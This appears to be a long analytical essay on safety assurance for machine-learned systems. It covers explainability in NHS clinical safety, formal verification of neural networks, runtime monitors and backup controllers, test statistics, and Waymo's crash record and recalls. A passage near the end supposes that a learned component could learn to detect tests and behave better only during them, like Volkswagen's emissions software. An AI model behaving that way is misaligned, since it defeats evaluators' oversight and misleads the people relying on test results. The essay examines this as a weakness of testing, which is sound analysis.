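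In one exercise, the group trained three models to predict heart attacks from artificial patient records. The neural network, which they treated as the black box most in need of explanation, had the lowest AUC, 0.80. Logistic regression had 0.90 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.96. These results suggest that a developer should choose one of the other models, which is a simpler safety measure than explaining the neural network.

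*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), by Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, is the most detailed proposal for changing existing rules. The National Health Service has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their software. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, but Gigiu points out that neither defines what evidence of interpretability an AI system needs.

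One proposal for clinical AI would add explanations at five points in the safety process without creating any new documents. Overall feature-importance scores would help staff identify hazards, and explanations of individual cases would help check whether the model's reasoning matches clinical expectations. Clinicians would then test whether they could use the explanations. The safety case would summarise the findings, and after release the hospital would watch for changes in the explanations.

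Much of this is sensible. If a sepsis model suddenly starts giving great weight to a patient's ward, staff should investigate even before they can confirm that its accuracy has fallen. Recording who examined the explanations and what they did about them would also make the safety case easier to audit. The weak point is using explanations of individual cases to verify a model's reasoning, because an explanation can match clinical expectations without accurately describing how the model reached its output. Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis system, so there is no evidence yet that the framework would catch more hazards or prevent more harm than the current process.

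Displays can also create hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis whose safety team had to revisit the hazard analysis after deployment began. One newly recognised hazard was that the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. A hospital that adopted Gigiu's framework would need to record misleading explanations as hazards in its log, as well as using explanations to identify other hazards.

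The EU legally requires high-risk systems to produce interpretable output, and European aviation guidance calls for explanations where users or engineers need them. The other documents mostly leave explanations optional. But even the strictest of these rules cover accuracy and robustness separately, so a manufacturer that explains every output still has to show how often the outputs are wrong.

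## What formal verification can prove

DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017 and on 17 August announced another programme, to guarantee that vehicles and other machines with learned components would behave safely, according to Geospatial World's *DARPA Assured Autonomy seeks to guarantee safety of learning-enabled autonomous systems*. Formal verification was one of the new programme's main methods. The explainability teams had barely started work by then, so failed explanations were not the reason researchers turned to safety guarantees.

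### Assured Autonomy

Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, argued in *Assured Autonomy* (2017) that testing alone would cost too much, citing a RAND Corporation report's figures of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. As an illustration, Neema suggested that the programme might cut the 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials a system needs by a factor of 1,000.

Assured Autonomy started from a requirement the machine had to meet, whereas the explainability programme measured how well people understood a system and whether they relied on it appropriately. Neema's example was an unmanned ship that must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Engineers would prove what they could about its design and use simulations to provoke unexpected behaviour. Much of the evidence would be conditional. For instance, a proof might hold only while the camera's images resemble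 those in the training data, so an onboard monitor would keep checking that they do. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls this continual assurance, because the safety argument changes as the system and its surroundings change.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first demonstrations. In one, teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT added their tools to a small Boeing test aircraft that taxied by itself. When the safety software detected an obstacle, it found a way around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its picture, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace also simulated a defect in a learned component and showed a monitor intervening. Some of the work on taxiing was statistical. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*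 (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) estimates how much confidence to place in a learned sensor, but does not try to prove it correct.

Researchers at HRL Laboratories, working with an army off-road vehicle, calculated which circumstances could make a learned component fail, then confirmed in simulation that those circumstances led to unsafe behaviour. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that had to inspect structures on the seabed without a map. DARPA reported that learning greatly reduced the mission's time and energy use, but this performance gain provides little information about safety.

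DARPA's account contains no failure rates, and Neema said important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world. But each safety demonstration paired a condition an observer could check, such as a blocked camera, with a required response, such as stopping.

Galois' *Assured Learning* describes another of the projects, which planned to train networks so that they would be provably correct. Oregon State University was a partner, so it was working on both DARPA programmes.

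### How a proof works

A verification problem has three parts: a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P. The claim to prove is

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies P

A verification tool tries to prove that every input in a set X produces an output with property P, or to find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates P. If the tool runs out of time, the engineer doesn't learn whether P holds for all of X.

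Verification can find faults that explaining a single decision misses, such as the one that made the steering controller turn the wrong way in strong glare. A faithful explanation of its decision on a dull day did not reveal the fault. But an engineer who had never thought about glare could still require that the controller never steer right when the car needs to go left. If the needed correction is 1 and the glare reading x₇ can be anything from 0 to 1, the output is 1 − 20·ReLU(x₇ − 0.9). A verifier would find that this falls to −1, a right turn, in full glare. The engineer could then retrain the network or restrict the operating domain to glare below 0.95, where the property holds.

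A second small network shows why proofs can be difficult:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1, and the engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is to work out a range for each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak to prove the claim. This bound includes the case where both ReLUs reach 1 at once, which can't happen because each input would have to be larger than the other.

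Splitting the problem into cases removes this impossible combination. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU is 0 and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, which proves that y ≤ 1.

A tool can also split each input's range in half, which gives four squares. Where both inputs are in the same half, they differ by at most 0.5, so each ReLU is at most 0.5 and their sum is at most 1. Where they are in different halves, one ReLU is 0 and the other is at most 1. Simple ranges are now enough to prove the claim. This works well with two inputs, but halving the range of every pixel value in a 32 by 32 colour picture would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

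Better bounds can avoid splitting altogether. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve the relationship between the two ReLUs, which separate ranges do not. In larger networks the bounds from these lines are usually still somewhat loose, so the best tools alternate between the two techniques, a method called branch and bound. They calculate bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and calculate again for each part.

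Computing an exact answer can take a very long time. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Tools can skip most of these, because many ReLUs never change state within X and many combinations are impossible. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes test problems that turn logic puzzles called 3-SAT into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. A tool that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any of these puzzles, which nobody knows how to do.

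The same report describes 60,000 checks that one of the organisers ran on six image classifiers, which researchers had trained to be easy to verify. Each check had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of them, about 5%, ran out of time. Those unfinished checks took 35 days of computing. Training networks to be easy to verify also made them less accurate. On one standard set of pictures, a network trained to withstand larger changes classified only 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 84% for the same design trained to withstand smaller changes.

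### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The best-known early success involved ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-warning systems that make decisions by looking them up in very large tables. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* describes compressing such a table into a neural network so that it would fit on small aircraft. The paper reports that the network performed about as well as the table in simulations, but simulations cannot cover every encounter.

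In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced a solver for ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The solver could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, it starts with values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may break some of its ReLU rules, such as an input of −2 with an output of 3 instead of 0. It fixes these violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to.

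The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and its five outputs correspond to possible turn instructions. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, gives an example of a property: if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the system should not raise an alert. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

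These competitions are the best record of what the tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems, including ACAS Xu and a large image classifier called VGG16. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 30 sets. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that uses straight-line bounds like those above. In the main part of the 2026 competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Here are some of its results:

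| Networks | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons each | Ten rules about turn instructions | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | Small changes to some or all of the pixels do not change the answer | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | The same, for small pictures | 127 proved and 33 disproved, out of 200 |
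| Object detector | Cut-down version of YOLOv2 | At least one box still finds the object after small changes | 66 proved, out of 72 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the answer | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, mostly limited to +1 and −1 | Small changes do not change the answer | None proved and 36 disproved, out of 45 |

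The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool proved every property of VGG16 and only about three-fifths of those for the transformers. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and a property that covers more inputs is generally harder to prove. The share for the transformers is also low partly because the organisers of that test had removed the images that were easy to settle.

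The VGG16 result meets a goal from DARPA's programme, at least for these properties. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* aimed to verify networks like VGG16 in, for example, under 60 minutes. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes per check.

The tools themselves can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but that set contains almost no known counterexamples, so it cannot expose a false proof. ACT lost points for ten answers on other problems. Many of the proofs also treat numbers as exact, while computers round them, so a borderline case can come out differently on real hardware.

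The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, lost no points for wrong answers and settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner in the main part. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. If AI makes powerful verifiers this quick to write, being able to check their output will matter more. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check. A safety case could then rest on that program, which can be much simpler than the tool that found the proof.

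### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A proof requires mathematical definitions of the inputs it covers and the property it establishes. Without a mathematical definition of "pedestrian", nobody can formally state, let alone prove, that a camera system detects every pedestrian. I think this is the most serious objection to formal verification for perception.

 

Researchers start from a picture that somebody has already labelled. For example, they take a photograph of a pedestrian and prove that the detector still finds her when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. The proof covers slight noise and some deliberate tampering, but not the same woman one step to the left, or a different pedestrian. Even tiny camera movements are hard to verify. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns an indoor camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction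 of a thousandth of a degree. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set.

A proof that a network gives the same answer under every slight change to the pixels would not have exposed the X-ray networks that relied on chest drains. A network can meet that condition and still base its answer on the drain.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the pictures. In one set of problems, the generator slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and the classifier must read all the versions correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In another set, the generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and a network must estimate that distance. Only five numbers control each picture, so a tool can search the possibilities thoroughly. Engineers care much more about these properties than about changes of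 1/255, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so someone still has to show that real roads look like those pictures.

The same difficulty arises with language. One set of test problems uses small networks that recognise medical questions or questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers draw a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, and verification tools try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box the same way. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

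The objection is much weaker for networks whose inputs are distances, speeds and angles, because engineers can state rules about those directly. Cofer (2023) reports two results that engineers can act on, from checks of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The checks confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also revealed that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

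### A proof covers only the modelled world

A correct rule about one decision does not guarantee a safe flight, because a collision-avoidance system gives a series of instructions, and each one changes the situation in which it gives the next. Genin and colleagues list this cumulative effect among the main obstacles to verification.

For years, researchers proved properties of ACAS Xu's prototype networks. Then *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft and found the combination unsafe. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered single instructions, and the danger came from a sequence of them.

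Researchers can prove properties of the whole loop, in which the network gives an instruction, the aircraft moves, and the network responds to the new position. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. It then widened the range of accelerations and turns the aircraft could make until the proof failed. This is more useful than a verdict of "safe" alone, because an operator can learn how far an aircraft can depart from the assumptions before the proof fails.

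*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the problem of proving a collision-avoidance network safe into two parts. Earlier researchers had identified instructions that keep the aircraft apart however long the encounter lasts, and had proved this without reference to any network. The remaining task is to prove that the network chooses only those instructions. For level flight, some of these proofs took about 20 minutes. In other cases the network failed. For example, after telling a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, it could tell the pilot to descend at that rate.

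All these proofs depend on equations for how aircraft move, and real aircraft may not follow them exactly. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a small drone but replaces the drone's equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them. A proof about that network might not hold for the drone. Neema acknowledged in 2017 that model-based assurance is only as good as the models' accuracy and the tests' coverage. HRL's team responded by adding a monitor that measures how far the real vehicle departs from the mathematical model.

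### Large models

In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit Assured Autonomy with advancing formal methods but still call them difficult to scale, because the number of possible situations grows quickly. The competitions support this view. To make the problems manageable, researchers gave the vision transformers only two or three layers and replaced most of the object detector with a much smaller network. The transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

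Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next word if the numbers representing its input changed very slightly. The method certified 40% of 50 samples at one level of change. It used a safety multiplier, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 because that eliminated the false certificates in their tests. The certificates therefore rest partly on testing and are weaker than a full proof. Today's leading models are far larger than GPT-2, and a model whose next word stays the same under small changes can still give an unsafe answer.

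Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will never, for instance, help someone make a weapon. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of "help", which is even harder to write than one of "pedestrian". Researchers hope that understanding a model's internal mechanisms will make some proofs easier.

### Proving the backup instead

Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the learned component. They let it control the machine but surround it with a simple monitor and a backup controller, and prove that these keep the machine safe whatever the learned component does. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) assumes that the learned component may behave unexpectedly and relies on the design around it to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

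Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. Between checks, the car can accelerate by at most 2 m/s², and the backup can brake at 7 m/s². The monitor leaves the network in control only if

d ≥ vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, τ is the time between checks, A is the greatest acceleration and b is the braking rate. The first two terms are the farthest the car can travel before the next check. The last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, the total is 1.4 + 0.01 + 14.4, or about 15.8 metres.

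The proof assumes that the car starts with enough room to stop. If the condition holds, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, 0.1 seconds later, whatever the network does. If the condition fails, the backup brakes immediately, while there is still room. So the car always stops in time. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds whether the network has 300 neurons or 300 billion.

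*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers adding a simple backup system the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until researchers can prove more about neural networks. It cites ASTM F3269-21, a standard for unmanned aircraft, as one of the first sets of recommendations for certifying such designs. It also describes a backup system already used on aircraft with human pilots, which takes over automatically if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. That system contains no machine learning. Its designers did not need to understand the pilot's reasoning, and the same design can work with a neural network in the pilot's place.

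A backup needs a safe action to take, such as stopping a taxiing aircraft. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a network that reads X-rays has no equivalent action. A cautious backup may also interrupt the learned controller so often that the controller is hardly worth having.

The proof for the car also depends on correct numbers. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 15.8 metres from an obstacle will hit it at about 30 km/h. The monitor also needs its own sensor, such as radar, to detect pedestrians the camera network misses. Engineers have to measure how often both sensors miss the same person.

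## What testing and monitoring can establish

Engineers can measure how often a camera and a radar miss the same pedestrian by putting people in front of both and counting, without knowing how the network turns pixels into a warning. A test requires only an input, an output and a way to tell whether the output is right, so it works as well on a network with billions of weights as on a human driver. Dong and colleagues argue that claims about learned components have to be probabilistic because the components' behaviour is so hard to predict case by case. Engineers can make such claims by counting failures.

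### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, so a miss in one does not make a miss in another more likely. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want to rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means 5%. The borderline value satisfies

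(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, engineers who see no failures in n independent, representative trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, all n trials would succeed at most 5% of the time.

The hypothetical safety case for the braking car allowed its classifier to miss one pedestrian in 20,000. To support that figure, the engineers need 60,000 encounters without a miss, about 95,000 if their test plan allows one miss, or about 126,000 if it allows two. They should choose the plan in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results meet the target will sometimes succeed by luck.

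The encounters also have to be separate. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 60,000 frames in about 33 minutes, but a network that misses a man in one frame will probably miss him in the next. If those frames show only 40 different people, the engineers have closer to 40 trials than 60,000.

Testing takes impractically long when the failures are very rare. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for a single unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running day and night.

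### How many miles a car would have to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 77 reported injuries. The miles required depend heavily on what the test has to show:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
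|---|---|---|
| The cars are no worse than human drivers, if they have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars are better than human drivers, if their true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The test in the last row also has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The 11 billion miles and 500 years that DARPA's Neema cited come from this row, and the 500 years assumes a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were only 5% better than people, the test would need 215 billion miles.

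Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before release, developers could not show by test-driving alone that their driverless cars were safe enough in terms of deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many were already on the road. Injuries and minor crashes are much easier to study because they happen more often.

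### Getting by with fewer trials

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, among other methods. Each of these reduces the road miles needed for testing by relying on an additional assumption.

Simulation depends on the simulated world resembling the real one in the ways that matter. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. The 82% is more impressive because drivers who start fatal crashes have often been speeding or drinking, and the software does neither. But crashes between human drivers include no examples of mistakes that only a robotaxi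 would make.

Engineers can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 happens in fog at dusk, and that the network misses 5% of those pedestrians. On the road, the engineers would see about one such miss in every 200,000 encounters. In a simulator, they can run 2,000 foggy encounters in an afternoon, count about 100 misses, and divide the 5% miss rate by 10,000 to get the contribution to the overall failure rate. This is very efficient, but it only covers conditions the engineers think to simulate, and the result depends on their estimate of how common those conditions are. If fog at dusk is really five times as common as they assumed, these misses alone use up half of the car's allowance of one in 20,000.

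Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will happen in use. A search that finds a thousand failures is excellent debug testing, but no one can estimate the failure rate from it without working out how often each kind of situation occurs.

Testing the parts separately also takes fewer trials, but it can underestimate how often they fail together. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. Engineers can check each sensor with a few thousand encounters, while testing the pair directly would take 3 million. But suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, when each sensor misses 5% of people, and each misses 0.05% the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses about one person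 in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person about once in 40,000 encounters, 25 times as often as they would if their misses were unrelated.

Staged deployment lets a company collect evidence while limiting the harm if it is wrong. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Even a car with ten times the human death rate would almost certainly not have killed anyone in 74,000 miles, so a small first stage is tolerable but provides almost no evidence about deaths. With each expansion, the company then assumes that the next city is enough like the last for the earlier evidence to apply.

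Prior evidence, meaning reasons to trust the component before the test begins, can reduce the testing needed the most. Engineers might be 90% sure that a classifier is practically perfect, and think that otherwise it misses one person in 2,000. After 1,500 encounters without a miss, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) puts the chance that they have the bad classifier at 5%. That is a kind of 95% confidence after 1,500 encounters instead of 60,000. If they had been only 50% sure at the start, the same test would leave a 32% chance of the bad classifier. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the initial 90%, which somebody has to justify. Dong and colleagues propose getting such prior knowledge from tests of how a component responds to small changes in its inputs, and combining it with data from operation.

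### The record of a working fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to the smallest of RAND's mileage figures for deaths. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By this comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death and 82% fewer involving any injury. Waymo uses the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

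The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, luck could affect the figure, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the true average over this distance were nine crashes, three or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time, and nine would still be about 85% below the human figure. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

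The company made these calculations itself, although it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention, so the IIHS researchers, Teoh and colleagues, read the accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

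Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (plausible range 60% to 75%). The researchers' coding was subjective but looks sensible, because the reports mentioned police involvement for 68% of the crashes coded "yes" and 16% of those coded "no".

The two comparisons use very different baselines, as their rates of injury crashes per million miles show:

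| | Human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| All cities, Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% lower |
| San Francisco, Waymo | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% lower |
| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% lower |

In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline for human drivers is five times the one used by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be the dangerous ones. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police figures for the whole urban area and instead left minor crashes out of the robotaxi count. Waymo's cars do far better than human drivers in both comparisons, which is stronger evidence than either comparison alone. With baselines this far apart, the two comparisons could not have established a 20%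 improvement.

Some of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from cars driving empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, and crashes with empty cars injured people less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are still driven without a passenger. Empty cars cannot fully explain the advantage, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell, by 82%, and a Waymo car's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

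Both comparisons exclude freeways. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so beating them is a lower standard than beating a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car is not necessarily "safe" just because it crashes less than people do. They also warn that the result may not apply to new cities or other companies. Their estimate for Austin, where Waymo had just started, was slightly worse than for human drivers, but it was based on two crashes.

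Even with these limits, the record shows that a system with learned components injures far fewer people than the drivers it replaces. But the evidence comes from miles driven while carrying the public, so it arrives only after the system is in use. Waymo itself treats the comparison as a check after the fact and relies on a safety case, with its own tests and acceptance criteria, to decide whether a new release is safe enough to use.

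### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A car on the road will eventually meet something that was missing from both its training and its tests. A runtime monitor can watch for this. One common design gives each new picture a score for how much it differs from the training pictures, and the car slows down if the score is above a threshold. Engineers have to choose the threshold, and there is no painless choice. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 scenes, of which 100 are truly unfamiliar. These numbers are invented:

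| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes caught (out of 100) | 95 | 70 |
| Unfamiliar scenes missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms (out of 99,900 ordinary scenes) | 4,995 | 100 |

With the low threshold, 98% of the alarms are false, because ordinary scenes are far more common than the ones the monitor should catch. Passengers would not put up with a car that slows down for no reason in one scene out of 20, and needless braking endangers the drivers behind. With the high threshold, the ride is pleasant, but the monitor misses 30 of the 100 scenes it should catch.

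A safety case needs the share of the classifier's dangerous errors that the monitor catches, and even the 95 doesn't measure that, because unfamiliar pictures and errors are different things. The network may classify a strange-looking bus correctly and fail on something familiar. The X-ray networks had seen plenty of chest drains in training, so a monitor of this kind would not be expected to raise an alarm at one.

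The monitor needs testing too, and the rule of three applies to it. To claim that it misses fewer than one unfamiliar scene in 100, engineers must test it on 300 such scenes and confirm that it detects every one. Those scenes have to represent surprises that have not happened yet, which makes them hard to sample. Monitors are much easier to justify for conditions that engineers can name in advance, such as darkness or the blocked camera in DARPA's taxiing demonstration.

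Monitoring also has to cover the whole fleet. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present data system is not good enough to track a large expansion continuously. American companies must report crashes but not mileage. Of the companies in the study, only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the others. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports by month and location, and say that people cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

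### When good test results mislead

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. Ellis and colleagues warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will mostly resemble past data. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, but much of the company's recent trouble came from freeways. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars. The software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past the signs that closed the ramps.

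The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* recounts that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November after three of them drove into restricted construction zones. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

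The 82% and the recalls are consistent because they concern different roads and different events. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, so a count of crashes could not have revealed it. Similarly, the X-ray network's overall score did not reveal the trouble with drains. Engineers choose what to count and can leave out something important.

Strictly, an updated network is a new component, and its count of failure-free trials starts at zero. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo defends this by arguing that smaller groups would give weaker statistics and that recent miles dominate the total. Pooling the miles is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it assumes that no recent version is much worse than the average.

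An update also may not fix the problem it was meant to fix. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, began to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. The count shows that the problem persisted, but not whether the rate rose or fell, because the fleet was also driving more by then.

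The last weakness is that a system may behave differently during testing. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a learned component could acquire similar behaviour through training if anything in its input distinguishes a test from real use. More tests of the same kind would then only produce more good results, and the rule of three would not apply because the trials would no longer be representative. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, so behavioural evidence can reveal the problem if the system cannot detect the measurement. Such measurements are easy to arrange for exhaust but much harder for a system that must not fail even once.

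### Would it help to understand the model?

Engineers trust a bridge under loads it has never carried because they know how steel behaves. There is a serious argument that testing a component nobody can read gives them no comparable reason to trust it outside the conditions they sampled. For example, a steering controller with a fault triggered by glare could drive a million miles on overcast days without failing, even though the fault is plain from its formula.

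The same kind of knowledge would help with the other gaps. If engineers could show that an update had not changed anything the network uses to recognise pedestrians, they could keep counting the miles driven before the update as evidence. If they could find the part of a system that detects tests, they would not have to disguise the tests. Knowledge of the mechanism could also give engineers a reason to be 90% sure that a system is safe before testing it, instead of 50%, so that a small test would be enough.

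An explanation can justify less testing only if it is right about the model and covers conditions that nobody has tested. A heatmap of one decision does not reliably meet either requirement. Understanding a network with millions of weights is also much harder than reading a formula with two active terms, and an engineer who finds one harmless mechanism may have missed a dangerous one beside it. A mistaken explanation could then do real damage, because engineers who relied on it would stop testing too early.

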